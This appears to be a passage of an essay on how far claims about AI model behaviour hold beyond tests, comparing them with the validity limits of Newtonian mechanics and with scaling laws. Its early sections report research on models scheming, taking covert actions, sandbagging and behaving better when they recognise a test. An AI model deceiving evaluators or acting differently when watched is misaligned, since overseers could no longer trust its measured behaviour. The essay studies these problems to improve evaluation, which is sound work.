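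Vishwarupe and colleagues have applied TRACE only to published incidents, so they have not yet measured a differential with it. The result also depends largely on which deployment-like contexts are chosen. They warn that a developer who makes that choice alone could use the audit to approve claims it had already planned to make, and they want independent auditors to be able to contest the choice.

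### Experiments that changed awareness

More direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers changed a model's awareness of being tested and watched its behaviour. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports such experiments, carried out with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The researchers measured covert actions, which they define as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. They trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about rules against deception before acting. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

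After the anti-scheming training, however, the models also showed more awareness of being tested. To find out whether this awareness affected the results, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed reasoning about the evaluation and less common when they added it. OpenAI concluded that greater awareness could explain some of the thirtyfold drop in covert actions, and that this part of the drop might not carry over to deployment. Awareness also rose after ordinary capability training, so leaving out the anti-scheming training would not be enough to avoid the problem.

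The same training had a smaller effect on conversations chosen to represent ordinary ChatGPT use, where it reduced deception from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI cautions that the two results use different methods and says it does not fully understand the difference. Awareness of being tested may explain it, but the training may also have transferred poorly to these conversations, which involved simpler kinds of deception, such as falsely claiming to have fixed a user's code.

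Vishwarupe and colleagues treat inversion in this case as a risk, not as something that has been demonstrated. Even after the model's remarks about being tested are removed, an evaluation may still differ from deployment in many other ways. The experiment shows that awareness can change the measured rate, but it does not provide a deployment rate for the formula.

Anthropic obtained a similar result by suppressing internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had become more prominent during alignment training, including one associated with fake or suspicious content. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes the experiment, which comes from the model's system card, in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. With some of these features suppressed, Claude mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This fits the idea that awareness of being tested had reduced misbehaviour. But a feature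 that responds to suspicious content may also help a model notice a fraudulent request, so suppressing it could increase misbehaviour for reasons unrelated to test awareness.

### Capability tests and alignment tests

Before most of this evidence existed, Evan Hubinger argued in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023) that some capability tests would remain trustworthy when alignment tests no longer were. He uses "alignment test" to mean a test of what a model would try to do, or its propensity. A model that knows it is in such a test and wants to pass can do so by behaving well.

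Hubinger doubts that testers can stop models from behaving differently under test by making tests more realistic. Checking something is often easier than producing it, so a cautious model could assume it is being tested until it sees evidence of deployment that testers couldn't fake. It would then be better at recognising tests than testers are at disguising them.

When testing capability, testers can also train the model on the task first. They can split a set of questions at random, train the model on one part with the correct answers, and test it on the other. If the model has been failing on purpose, the training should stop this. To keep failing, the model would have to influence how training changes it, which Hubinger calls gradient hacking and expects to be very difficult.

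When testers can recognise a good answer but can't write one, they have to use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts. Hubinger considers this less reliable, because there is nothing to reward if the model never succeeds.

Neither method works for alignment. Once testers have trained a model to do something, its behaviour no longer shows what it would have done by default. Hubinger hoped researchers would eventually assess alignment by how well they understood a model's internal workings, but wrote that nobody yet knew how to measure that understanding reliably.

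The argument does not apply to ordinary capability benchmarks, which involve no training on the task. Hubinger expected these to become as untrustworthy as alignment tests, and later evidence partly supports this. The explanations of Claude's internal activity showed signs of awareness of being tested more often on SWE-bench Verified, a capability benchmark, than on the test of destructive actions. In the BrowseComp case, recognising the test led the model to behave in a way that undermined the measurement.

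In BrowseComp, the answer key made the model look more capable than it was, which could mislead a customer but would not hide a dangerous ability. Hubinger's method addresses the opposite error, in which a model fails deliberately and could hide such an ability. None of the experiments described here tested that method on a model that was trying to fail, so the case for it still depends mainly on his reasoning about how training works.

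Hubinger thought that to trust a test without such training, a tester would probably have to believe that the model was unaware of its situation. Li and colleagues' results make that hard to believe of current models. But a test could also be sound if the model recognised it and behaved as it would anywhere else.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

*Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* presents the main evidence that recognising a test often makes little difference to a model's behaviour. The researchers tested eight open-weight models (models whose learned parameters anyone can download) on 500 items from each of four benchmarks, covering safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinions. About a third of the way through a model's reasoning, they inserted a sentence about being evaluated, then let the model continue. For comparison, they inserted a sentence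 about the model's own thinking that did not mention evaluation. The answers were almost the same in both cases. Removing the models' own remarks about being evaluated also had little effect.

Inserting the sentence at the start of the reasoning had a larger effect, raising the share of noncommittal answers to political questions by 11.3 percentage points. The researchers suggest that models usually settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards, so mentioning it does not cause the answer.

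The averages hide some large changes. GPT-OSS-120b's political answers moved 26.1 points to the left, while other models that changed became more noncommittal. These shifts partly cancelled out. The models also rarely gave unsafe or misaligned answers in any condition, so awareness of being tested could not make them much safer. By contrast, o3 had taken covert actions in 13% of cases before its anti-scheming training. The small effects in one study are therefore compatible with the clear effects in the other.

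Other results for open-weight models conflict. According to Bharadwaj's summary, the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that newer models more often write that they are being tested, and that this inflates measured safety. The researchers who found little effect reply that the causal evidence for the opposing view comes from one model on one benchmark.

How a model interprets the purpose of a test may affect its behaviour more than whether it mentions a test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined Qwen3-32B on a set of safety prompts. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the prompt as a test of ability, such as following instructions, than when it treated the prompt as a test of its boundaries. A study that counts both as "awareness" could find a small average effect even if the two had large effects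 in opposite directions.

Altering a model's written reasoning can also miss an effect that never appears in writing. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add certain labels to computer code more often in test-like contexts. They then resampled the reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. The gap in labelling between test-like and deployment-like contexts was still 7 points in their main model and 65 points in a smaller one. Because they had trained the models to behave this way, the results don't show how often the behaviour arises by itself.

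The rate at which a model recognises tests is a poor estimate of how much its behaviour changes when it is tested. If a system card reports that a model stated awareness of being tested in 9% of transcripts, readers still do not know whether it behaved differently in those transcripts or in the other 91%. Recognition alone is not enough reason to reject a test result. Nor do the small effects found in open-weight models justify assuming that testing has no effect on another model's behaviour.

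### Whether a realistic comparison is possible

Measuring how much a model's behaviour changes under testing requires contexts that resemble deployment, and those may be hard to build. The replayed ChatGPT conversations that Williams and colleagues used to forecast misbehaviour are among the best available. They found that models identified these conversations as evaluations about as often as they did real use, and much less often than they did traditional evaluations.

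Li and colleagues found a remaining problem with replayed conversations. Every judging model rated conversations written by Claude as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini. Replacing up to nine of the most recent messages with the judging model's own did not remove the difference, because earlier messages still had the original model's style. They recommend using conversations from the same model family as the model being tested. OpenAI can do this for a new GPT model, but an outside evaluator who has only public conversations with other companies' models cannot.

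Adding realistic detail may not be enough to keep a model from recognising a test. In tests where a model has an opportunity to act against its instructions, *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness of being tested depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was. For example, a detailed company background would not hide the test if no employee would make the request.

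The maker of the customer-service assistant can probably build a good comparison. It can replay real customer messages with invented accounts in place of real ones, and check for disclosures after release. A developer who wants to know whether a model would sabotage its own oversight has no such record to replay. The developer can stage an opportunity for sabotage, but the model may recognise that it is staged, and the developer cannot responsibly offer a real chance to cause serious harm. Vishwarupe and colleagues would class the resulting claim as undetermined.

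## How scientific theories come to have known limits

Physicists still use Newton's mechanics, more than a century after Einstein's relativity replaced it, because they know where it goes wrong and by how much. In Newton's theory, a body of mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy ½mv². In special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, its kinetic energy is

T = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − (v/c)²)

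and c is the speed of light. At speeds well below c, γ is close to

γ = 1 + ½(v/c)² + ⅜(v/c)⁴ + …

Substituting this into the formula for T gives

T = ½mv² × (1 + ¾(v/c)² + …)

Newton's formula leaves out the terms after the 1 in the brackets, so it is too low by a fraction of about ¾(v/c)². That fraction reaches 1% when v is about 0.115c, or roughly 35,000 kilometres per second, so below that speed Newton's formula is accurate to within 1%.

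No spacecraft has come near this limit. The fastest, the Parker Solar Probe, has reached about 190 kilometres per second, where the error is about three parts in ten million. Electrons in an old television tube travelled at about 0.3c, and for them the formula gives an energy about 7% too low. At LEP, an accelerator at the European laboratory CERN, electrons had more than 200,000 times mc² of kinetic energy and still moved slower than light, as Comay points out in *Special Relativity is an Excellent Theory*. Newton's formula gives less than ½mc² at any speed below c, so for those electrons its result is too low by a factor of more than 400,000.

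The limit of 0.115c applies only to a 1% error in kinetic energy. Momentum is mv in Newton's theory and γmv in relativity, so Newton's value is too low by a fraction of only about ½(v/c)². The table gives the speed at which each quantity reaches a given error.

| Tolerated error | Kinetic energy | Momentum |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.36c | 0.44c |
| 1% | 0.115c | 0.14c |
| One part in a million | 0.0012c | 0.0014c |

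To state a theory's domain of validity, a physicist must name a quantity, a range of conditions and a tolerated error. "Newtonian mechanics works at everyday speeds" gives only a vague range. Speed alone may not be enough to describe that range. The electron in a hydrogen atom moves at less than 1% of the speed of light, where relativity changes its kinetic energy by only about four parts in 100,000. Yet Newtonian mechanics fails for the atom, because it allows the electron any energy, while hydrogen atoms have only certain energies. The range must therefore also exclude systems small enough for quantum effects to matter.

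### Established theories

Rohrlich and Hardin (1983), in *Established Theories*, call a theory established when it is mature and has known validity limits. They argue that these limits protect an established theory from being falsified by the theory that supersedes it. For example, a measurement on a fast electron refutes the statement that kinetic energy is ½mv² at every speed, but not the statement that ½mv² is accurate to within 1% at speeds below 0.115c, which relativity implies.

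Rohrlich and Hardin also hold that a theory's validity limits make its approximate truth quantitative. Philosophers often call Newton's mechanics "approximately true", but an engineer deciding whether to use it needs more than that description, which the table above provides for two quantities.

Comay takes a similar view. He defines a theory's domain of validity as the set of experiments relevant to it, and notes that nobody expects the physics of planetary motion to predict an eagle's path. If one theory's domain lies entirely inside another's, the narrower theory is not "wrong", and physicists will usually prefer it within its own domain because its mathematics is simpler. The narrower theory also constrains the wider one. Any proposed replacement for Newton's mechanics had to agree with it at low speeds, so Newton's successes ruled out many candidates before anyone had tested them at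 high speeds.

However, the fraction ¾(v/c)² comes from relativity, so Newton could not have calculated it. His mechanics was very successful for more than two centuries, but nobody knew at what speeds it would become inaccurate. By Rohrlich and Hardin's definition, it was not yet established with respect to speed. A theory may become established only when its successor arrives, which does not help anyone decide how far to trust the best theory they have.

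Limits calculated in this way also depend on the successor theory being right. Newton's kinetic energy is within 1% of Einstein's below 0.115c, which follows from their formulas alone. To conclude that it is within 1% of the true energy, physicists need evidence that Einstein's formula is accurate at those speeds. They have a great deal of it, so a future replacement for relativity could move the limit only slightly.

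### Closed theories and open ones

Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, thought Newtonian mechanics was perfectly accurate within a limited domain, not just accurate to within a known margin of error. He called such a theory "closed" and considered its description of its domain final. His other examples were the statistical theory of heat, electromagnetism together with special relativity, and quantum mechanics. In his view, the concepts of a closed theory depend on one another so closely that nobody can change one and keep the rest. Physicists therefore cannot improve the theory by small adjustments. Where it fails they need a new set of concepts, but the old theory stays correct wherever its own concepts apply.

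Paul Dirac, another founder of quantum mechanics, thought that every theory remains open to revision, even those that physicists have replaced. In 1938, long after quantum mechanics had replaced the classical theory of the electron for atoms, he reworked the classical theory because he thought that some problems of the quantum theory came from it. Heisenberg would have seen this as trying to revise a theory that was already finished.

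The philosopher Alisa Bokulich compares the two men's views in *Open or Closed?* (2004). In *Heisenberg Meets Kuhn* (2006), she criticises Heisenberg for offering no independent way to tell where a theory's concepts apply. Without one, his claim that a closed theory is always right where its concepts apply risks being circular.

Mercury's orbit shows the difficulty. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slowly round the Sun. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, Newton's theory explains 531 arc-seconds of this movement per century by the effect of the other planets (an arc-second is 1/3600 of a degree). Einstein's theory of gravity, general relativity, later explained the remaining 43 or so. Mercury has a mass, a position and a speed, so Newton's concepts seem to apply to it, but Newton's prediction is slightly wrong.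 Heisenberg could answer that this error shows the concepts do not quite apply after all. But if a failed prediction is the only sign that the concepts do not apply, no observation could count against the theory. The philosopher Imre Lakatos described mathematicians saving conjectures in much the same way, by redefining their terms to exclude each counterexample.

The kinetic-energy calculation also counts against the claim that Newtonian mechanics is perfectly accurate within its domain. Newton's error at low speeds is ¾(v/c)², which is zero only for a body at rest. If "perfectly accurate" means "accurate to within what anyone can measure", the domain will shrink whenever instruments improve, so its description is not final.

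Rohrlich and Hardin's validity limits can avoid the circle. An experimenter can measure an electron's speed first, compare it with the limit of 0.115c, and know before measuring its energy whether Newton's formula should be accurate to 1%. If the formula is then off by 5% at 0.1c, the experiment has shown that the stated limit is wrong. Comay's definition is less clear on this point. He counts a theory as mistaken when its predictions conflict with experiments inside its domain, but this is a real test only if physicists decide which experiments fall inside the domain without looking at the results.

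### Limits found inside a theory

Physicists can sometimes estimate where a theory will fail without having its successor. An effective theory is built to be accurate over a limited range, and its own structure indicates where it stops being reliable. In *Effective Theories and Infinite Idealizations*, Rivat (2020) calls these limits intrinsic. Limits are extrinsic if physicists discover them only by comparing predictions with data from the scale at which the theory fails.

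His simplest example is gravity. In Newton's theory, a body at distance r from a mass M accelerates towards it at GM/r², where G is the gravitational constant. The acceleration becomes infinite at r = 0, but this is not a useful limit because bodies in an experiment are always some distance apart. No other distance stands out, because G and the masses cannot be combined to give a length without also using a speed, and Newton's law contains no special speed.

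To build an effective version, a physicist supposes that the law fails at some short distance r₀, without knowing how large r₀ is or what happens there. The physicist then adds every correction that depends on r₀/r and respects the symmetries of the original law, such as being the same in all places and directions:

acceleration = (GM/r²) × (1 + a₁(r₀/r) + a₂(r₀/r)² + a₃(r₀/r)³ + …)

The coefficients a₁, a₂ and so on are unknown until experiments measure them. For illustration, the table uses 1 for all of them and shows the value of the bracket, which multiplies Newton's acceleration.

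| Distance | One correction | Three corrections | Ten corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100r₀ | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 10r₀ | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 2r₀ | 1.50 | 1.88 | 2.00 |
| r₀ | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| ½r₀ | 3 | 15 | 2,047 |

Far from the mass, further corrections make almost no difference, so a physicist can leave them out. At r₀ every correction is as large as the one before it, so a prediction would need infinitely many coefficients, and nobody can make the infinitely many measurements needed to find them. Each version with a fixed number of corrections still gives a definite answer there, but the answers grow without limit as corrections are added. Rivat takes this pattern as the sign that the theory is likely to fail at r₀.

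Diverging corrections are evidence that a theory is failing, but they don't prove it, because the inference relies on experience with other theories. When an effective theory shows small errors at shorter distances, physicists can add a correction to remove them, but the corrected version then goes wrong more quickly at even shorter distances. In practice, they then start looking for a new theory.

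The equation does not give r₀, but an astronomer could have estimated it from Mercury's orbit before general relativity existed. If only the first correction matters, the point of closest approach advances by about πa₁r₀/p radians per orbit, where p is a length set by the orbit's size and shape, about 55 million kilometres for Mercury. The unexplained advance of 43 arc-seconds per century is about 5 × 10⁻⁷ radians per orbit, so a₁r₀ is about 9 kilometres. If a₁ is roughly 1, Newton's law should fail about 9 kilometres from the centre of a body with the mass of the Sun.

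General relativity gives 3 kilometres. In this example, Rivat identifies r₀ with the Schwarzschild radius, 2GM/c², which is the radius of a black hole of mass M. The estimate from Mercury's orbit is therefore too large by only a factor of three, although Mercury never comes within 45 million kilometres of the Sun. The Sun's radius is about 700,000 kilometres, so the limit hardly matters for the Sun. But a typical neutron star has more than the Sun's mass within a radius of about 12 kilometres. An astronomer in 1900 could have predicted that Newton's law would be badly wrong near such an object, decades before anyone observed one.

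That prediction would have needed two assumptions. The first was that a₁ is close to 1. Mercury's orbit determines only the product of a₁ and r₀, so if a₁ were 0.001, the limit would be 9,000 kilometres. Physicists usually make this assumption about coefficients of this kind and call it naturalness, and Rivat lists it among the things needed to estimate a limiting scale. The second was that the 43 arc-seconds came from a fault in the law of gravity. Urbain Le Verrier, who reported the discrepancy in 1859, suspected an undiscovered planet instead, which was reasonable, since he had helped to find Neptune by explaining irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. If a hidden planet had been responsible, the calculation would have produced a meaningless r₀.

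So even intrinsic limits depend on measurements, but with an effective theory physicists can make those measurements where the theory still works well. This also avoids the circular reasoning in Heisenberg's account, because the estimate of r₀ comes from observations far from r₀ and a later experiment near r₀ can contradict it.

Some theories have no such limiting scale. Rivat concludes that if physicists have no way to estimate such a theory's limits in advance and no evidence that it will hold in new conditions, its domain of empirical validity is just the range over which they have found it accurate. The lack of a built-in limit is no reason to expect a theory to be accurate everywhere, since Newton's original law has no such limit and still fails in some conditions.

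Physicists now use effective theories for fluids, gravity and particle physics. In some quantum field theories the breakdown is sharper, because the predictions become inconsistent near the limiting energy even with only a few corrections. Physicists improve Newton's law by adding small corrections, which supports Dirac's view over Heisenberg's, since Heisenberg thought a closed theory could not be improved this way. Close to r₀, though, no finite number of corrections is enough, and physicists need new concepts, as Heisenberg expected.

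### What a successor must recover

Confidence in these limits rests largely on the expectation that a new theory will agree with the old one where the old one worked. Niels Bohr relied on a version of this expectation while developing quantum theory, looking for agreement with classical physics where the steps between energy levels become relatively small. Heinz Post extended the idea in *Correspondence, Invariance and Heuristics* (1971). Under his generalised correspondence principle, an acceptable new theory must explain the well-confirmed part of its predecessor's success.

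*To What Physics Corresponds* describes Post's thesis as historical and methodological, meaning that scientists have kept what was well confirmed and that they are right to do so. It also stresses that physicists carry over patterns and internal connections as well as laws and experimental facts. It discusses only physics, because similar considerations seem unlikely to apply to any other empirical science.

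Crowther (2017), in *Inter-theory Relations in Quantum Gravity*, makes the requirement more precise. Two theories correspond if they give approximately the same results wherever their domains overlap. Reduction is a special case in which the overlap covers the whole of one theory's domain and physicists can, in principle, derive that theory's results from the other. Newton's mechanics reduces to relativity in this sense for ordinary moving bodies. However, a more fundamental theory need not have the wider domain. The theory of the forces that bind quarks is more fundamental than atomic theory but covers fewer kinds of phenomena, so atomic theory reduces only to a combination of that theory and other parts of particle physics.

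The principle is especially important in the search for a quantum theory of gravity. Physicists expect to need one only in extreme conditions that they can hardly observe, so they have almost no new data to guide them. But they know any such theory must reproduce the results of general relativity wherever that theory has succeeded. Crowther treats this requirement as part of what it means to be a theory of quantum gravity.

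Post's principle is easier to dispute as a claim about history. Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) gives many cases in which scientists did not preserve the old theory. Copernicus did not keep all the devices of Ptolemy's astronomy, and Newton dropped most of the laws of Descartes's physics. As far as Laudan knows, nobody criticised the wave theory of light for failing to preserve the mechanisms of the earlier particle theory. He thinks that in practice scientists accept a successful theory whether or not it contains its predecessor's laws and mechanisms.

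Most of these cases concern mechanisms, and the correspondence principle is more plausible for predictions. An astronomer who abandoned Ptolemy's circles would still need to predict where Mars would appear. But Laudan says that confirmed predictions and observable laws have sometimes been lost too. One of his cases is the classical thesis that the laws of physics are the same in a mirror image of the world, which later physics contradicted. This case is better described as the discovery of a limit than as a loss. As far as anyone knows, mirror symmetry still holds for gravity and electromagnetism. It fails for the weak nuclear force, which the classical evidence did not test.

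The phlogiston theory is a harder case for Post's principle. Chemists in the eighteenth century explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston. Thomas Kuhn pointed out in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that the theory also explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do, since all metals were supposed to contain phlogiston. The oxygen theory that replaced it had no explanation for this. Defenders of Post can reply that the phlogiston explanation had never been well confirmed, but if they decide what was well confirmed by looking at what survived, no case could count against the principle.

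### Changes of meaning

Kuhn also argued that Newton's theory is not a special case of Einstein's, even at low speeds. Mass is conserved in Newton's theory but can be converted to and from energy in Einstein's. Someone who derives ½mv² from relativity gets a formula that looks like Newton's, but its m stands for Einstein's mass, so on Kuhn's view the formula is still part of Einstein's theory. He accepted that the two masses may be measured in the same way at low speeds, but denied that they are the same concept.

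One reply separates what a word refers to from what people believe about it. In Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam's causal theory of reference, a scientific term refers to whatever caused the effects that led scientists to introduce it. "Electricity" can then refer to the same thing in every theory of electricity, even though the theories describe it differently, and a later theory can improve on an earlier one by describing that thing more accurately. But this makes successful reference almost inevitable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. "Phlogiston", for example, would refer to whatever causes burning. Philosophers have responded by requiring the cause to fit some of the original description too, which makes reference partly dependent on theory again, the result they wanted to avoid.

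A weaker reply to Kuhn is enough to defend a domain of validity. An experimenter can stop an electron in a block of metal and measure how much the block warms up. Newton's formula and Einstein's both predict that heat, and the experimenter can compare the numbers without settling whether the two theories mean the same thing by "mass". Kuhn's objection therefore doesn't undermine the agreement to within 1%, though it still counts against the stronger claim that Einstein's description of the world contains Newton's.

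Kuhn also objected that if defenders of an old theory may restrict it to the phenomena and the precision that experiments have already covered, they can save any theory that was ever successful, including the phlogiston theory. He argued that this would also remove scientists' main reason for looking for better theories. If nobody had expected Newton's theory to predict Mercury's motion to the last arc-second, the 43 arc-seconds per century it left unexplained would not have been a problem to solve.

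This is a good argument against drawing the boundary around whatever has worked so far. It is weaker against a limit such as 0.115c, which follows from a general formula, applies to bodies that nobody has tested, and could have proved wrong. Newton's successors also found the formula because physicists had applied his theory more widely than its evidence strictly allowed. Scientists may need to apply a theory boldly while looking for its limits, then more cautiously once others rely on it.

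### Successful theories about things that do not exist

Laudan mainly argued against scientific realism, the view that mature scientific theories are approximately true and that the unobservable things they describe exist. Realists argue that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. Laudan replied that many theories succeeded even though their central terms refer to nothing real.

Laudan's best example is the aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought filled space and carried light waves. Augustin Fresnel's wave theory, which assumed an aether, predicted a bright spot at the centre of the shadow of a round disc. Experiment confirmed this surprising prediction. James Clerk Maxwell, who developed the theory of electromagnetism, remarked that the aether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics. Physicists now believe there is no aether. Laudan's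 list of similar cases includes phlogiston, the heat fluid called caloric, and the crystal spheres of ancient astronomy. He suggests that for every successful theory whose terms refer to real things, one could find six whose terms do not, but he offers no count to support this ratio.

Laudan also denies that such theories can be limiting cases of their successors. He holds that an old theory is a limiting case of a new one only if the new theory gives every quantity in the old theory nearly the same value under suitable conditions. Aether theorists wrote about the aether's density and compressibility, but relativity has no aether, so it gives no value for the aether's density under any conditions. Some textbook derivations of Newton's mechanics also seem suspect to him because they let the speed of light become infinite, which contradicts relativity's premise that it has a fixed value. He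 adds that this flaw is easy to repair by letting the body's speed approach zero instead, as in the kinetic-energy calculation.

Rohrlich and Hardin use their account of established theories to defend realism against Laudan. The account easily excludes much of his list, since nobody ever worked out the range over which the theory of bodily humours predicts illness to within a stated error. But Laudan had already identified a problem with confining realism to "mature" sciences. Some realists define a mature science as one whose theories become limiting cases of their successors, which makes it true by definition that mature theories survive. Rohrlich and Hardin's definition could have the same fault if a theory's limits become known only when its successor recovers it. It would avoid the fault where physicists can estimate a theory's limits before then, as they do with effective theories.

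Other realists, including Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos, defend only the parts of a theory that produced its successes. Calculations in the caloric theory, for example, did not need the assumption that heat is a material substance. Henri Poincaré suggested in 1900 that the part that survives when a theory is replaced is its mathematics. Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface reflects reappear in Maxwell's theory, where they apply to electromagnetic fields rather than motions of the aether. John Worrall revived this position in 1989 as structural realism.

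The philosopher Kyle Stanford objects that realists use today's theories to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts produced its success, so it is no surprise that they pick the same parts. Psillos answers with the case of Mercury. Einstein took it for granted that Newton's law of attraction explained the 531 arc-seconds, so he had identified the source of Newton's success before he had a theory to replace it. This shows that scientists can identify the working part of a theory without relying on its successor, but the working part was unusually easy to find in this case. Maxwell would presumably have named the aether, which physicists later abandoned, as a working part of the theory of light.

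The statistics behind Laudan's argument are also open to question. Peter Lewis showed that false theories could outnumber true ones among successful theories even if success were a good test of truth. Suppose that only one theory in 50 is true, that every true theory succeeds, and that 5% of false ones do. Of 1,000 theories, 20 would be true and successful, while 49 of the 980 false ones would also succeed. About 71% of successful theories would then be false, because true theories are rare. Success can therefore be evidence that a theory is true, even though a particular successful theory may still be more likely to be false.

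Moti Mizrahi objected that Laudan had not chosen his cases at random. In Mizrahi's own random sample of 40 theories, scientists accepted 72% and had abandoned only 15%. But Laudan's argument concerns the possibility that scientists will later abandon theories they accept today, so the sample cannot refute it.

The philosopher Porter Williams defends a more modest realism about quantum fields, based on effective theories, in *Scientific Realism Made Effective* (2017). A realist of this kind believes only what a theory implies about the scales at which it is reliable. Effective theories of quantum fields describe a field with a value at every point of space, however close together the points are. But Rivat shows that the success of these theories gives no good reason to believe that the field is continuous, because they are unreliable at very short distances. Rivat suggests that realists may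 have to specify a scale when they claim that a theory is approximately true.

Laudan accepted that false theories can remain useful, and he says that Newtonian mechanics and wave optics are still highly successful across a broad range of applications. His argument matters more when someone uses a theory's account of unobservable things to predict what happens outside that range. Physicists could apply Fresnel's equations to a new kind of glass whether or not there was an aether. But if light travelled through a stationary aether, its measured speed should have varied slightly with direction as the Earth moved through it. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for this variation in 1887 and did not find it.

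## Where the comparison with scientific theories holds and where it fails

Suppose the customer-service assistant leaks an address through a tool call. Its maker might reply that the claim covered only chats without tools, just as Newton's formula for kinetic energy covers only speeds well below that of light. In full, the argument runs:

1. A theory with stated limits stays useful after scientists have a better one, and its failures outside those limits do not refute it.
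2. A claim about how a model behaves is an empirical generalisation, as a scientific theory is.
3. Developers should therefore state the limits of their claims, and behaviour outside those limits does not refute the claims.

Line 1 is Rohrlich and Hardin's view of established theories. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) applies part of that view to AI. It calls for a theory of how neural networks learn that is explicit about where it breaks down, as every branch of physical science is. But this would be a general theory of training. Neither work applies the argument to a developer's claim about one product, so extending it to such a claim needs a separate defence.

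Half of the conclusion holds without the comparison to physics. A leak through a tool cannot contradict a claim about chats without tools, however poor the evidence for that claim. Narrowing the scope of a prediction protects it in the same way, even if the prediction is baseless. Physicists have a stronger reason to trust Newton's formula within its limits, since they expect it to be accurate to within 1% below 0.115c even for bodies that nobody has measured. A developer who invokes Newton is entitled to the same confidence only if claims about models resemble mechanics in the ways that gave physicists theirs.

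### How far a task is from the tests

An experimenter who has tested Newton's formula at 5% and 10% of the speed of light knows that 7% lies between the tested speeds and that 50% lies far outside them. But there is no agreed way to measure how far apart two AI tasks are. If a developer tested a model on short English chats without tools, a long chat in Spanish and a short English chat with a tool both differ from those tests, but nobody can say which differs more.

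Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, describes the tasks a general-purpose model can attempt as a space with very many dimensions, because users can combine tasks freely, for instance by asking for an equation to be solved in Latin verse. The number of test cases needed for the same coverage grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Even when tasks have an obvious order, as chess opponents do by rating, a model's performance may not follow it. Burden imagines a chess program that beats the world champion and loses to an amateur. For such a program, a win against a strong player would be no evidence that it could beat a weaker one.

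The ability scales of Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues are the best reply to this objection, because they rate each question on 18 kinds of demand. With six levels on each scale, there are about 100 trillion possible combinations, and the study used 16,108 questions. But testers don't need to cover every combination if greater demands only ever make success less likely. A model that reliably answers one question should then also answer any question that demands no more on any scale. Some pairs of questions can't be ranked this way, however. If a question needs more reasoning but less knowledge than the tested ones, it is unclear whether it falls inside the tested range.

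This reasoning fails for propensities, which can be too strong as well as too weak, and for which testers have no comparable scales.

Physics also needs more than one variable to describe where a theory holds, since the limits of Newton's mechanics involve size as well as speed. Physicists know that both matter and can explain why, while AI testers often discover that a feature matters only after a model fails because of it. The comparison with physics is closest for narrow tasks. For example, Burden suggests reporting the largest maze that a system can reliably solve. Maze size gives a limit on an ordered scale, much as speed does, although the layout of the walls may matter too.

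### How the error grows

At speeds well below that of light, relativity shows that Newton's formula underestimates kinetic energy by a fraction of about ¾(v/c)², so a physicist can calculate the error even for speeds that nobody has tested. There is no similar formula for predicting how the maker's result of zero disclosures in 1,000 chats would change once the assistant has tools. The disclosure rate might stay near zero, rise slightly or jump to 50%, and the test result is compatible with all three.

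Scaling laws are the closest equivalent in AI. They relate a model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, to its size and the amount of text it was trained on. A common form is:

L = ε + A/pᵃ + B/dᵇ

Here p is the number of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), d is the amount of training text, and ε is the loss that would remain no matter how large p and d became. Researchers fit ε and the other constants to results from trained models.

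In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted such laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them on models with up to 268 million, about eight times the largest size in the fit. The laws extrapolated well only when they had searched thoroughly for good training settings. They could see no law when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, but obtained an accurate one when they tried 256.

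Further out, laws fitted to separate samples of training runs diverged, even though they agreed near the data. The main source of the trouble is ε, which small models hardly constrain. An invented example shows how this happens. Let x be a model's size relative to the smallest one tested, and leave out the data term:

Law 1: L = 1 + x^(−0.3)

Law 2: L = 0.5 + 1.5x^(−0.178)

| Size relative to the smallest model | Law 1 | Law 2 |
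|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 64 | 1.29 | 1.22 |
| 512 | 1.15 | 0.99 |
| 32,768 | 1.04 | 0.74 |

Between sizes 1 and 8, the laws differ by at most about 0.015, a gap that variation between training runs could easily hide. A researcher with data only from that range could not choose between the laws, which make very different predictions for large models.

Lourie and colleagues met this problem when they compared two network designs. The design that did worse at the sizes they tested appeared to overtake the other at larger sizes when they fitted a separate ε for each, but not when they assumed that both had the same ε. They advise trusting the laws mainly near the data. This advice is less precise than a limit of 0.115c, but comparing the fits did let them see how quickly the uncertainty grew.

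A low loss also does not guarantee good performance on a particular task. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them. On the others, performance fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or was too noisy to show a trend. Performance on one set of common-sense questions followed a clean trend in one group's experiments but not in another's, which used different model designs and a different number of answer choices. Lourie, Hu and Cho want a theory that explains exactly where scaling is unpredictable, which would be a known limit in the physicists' sense. Their data came from only two projects, and they expect better methods may make scaling laws more reliable.

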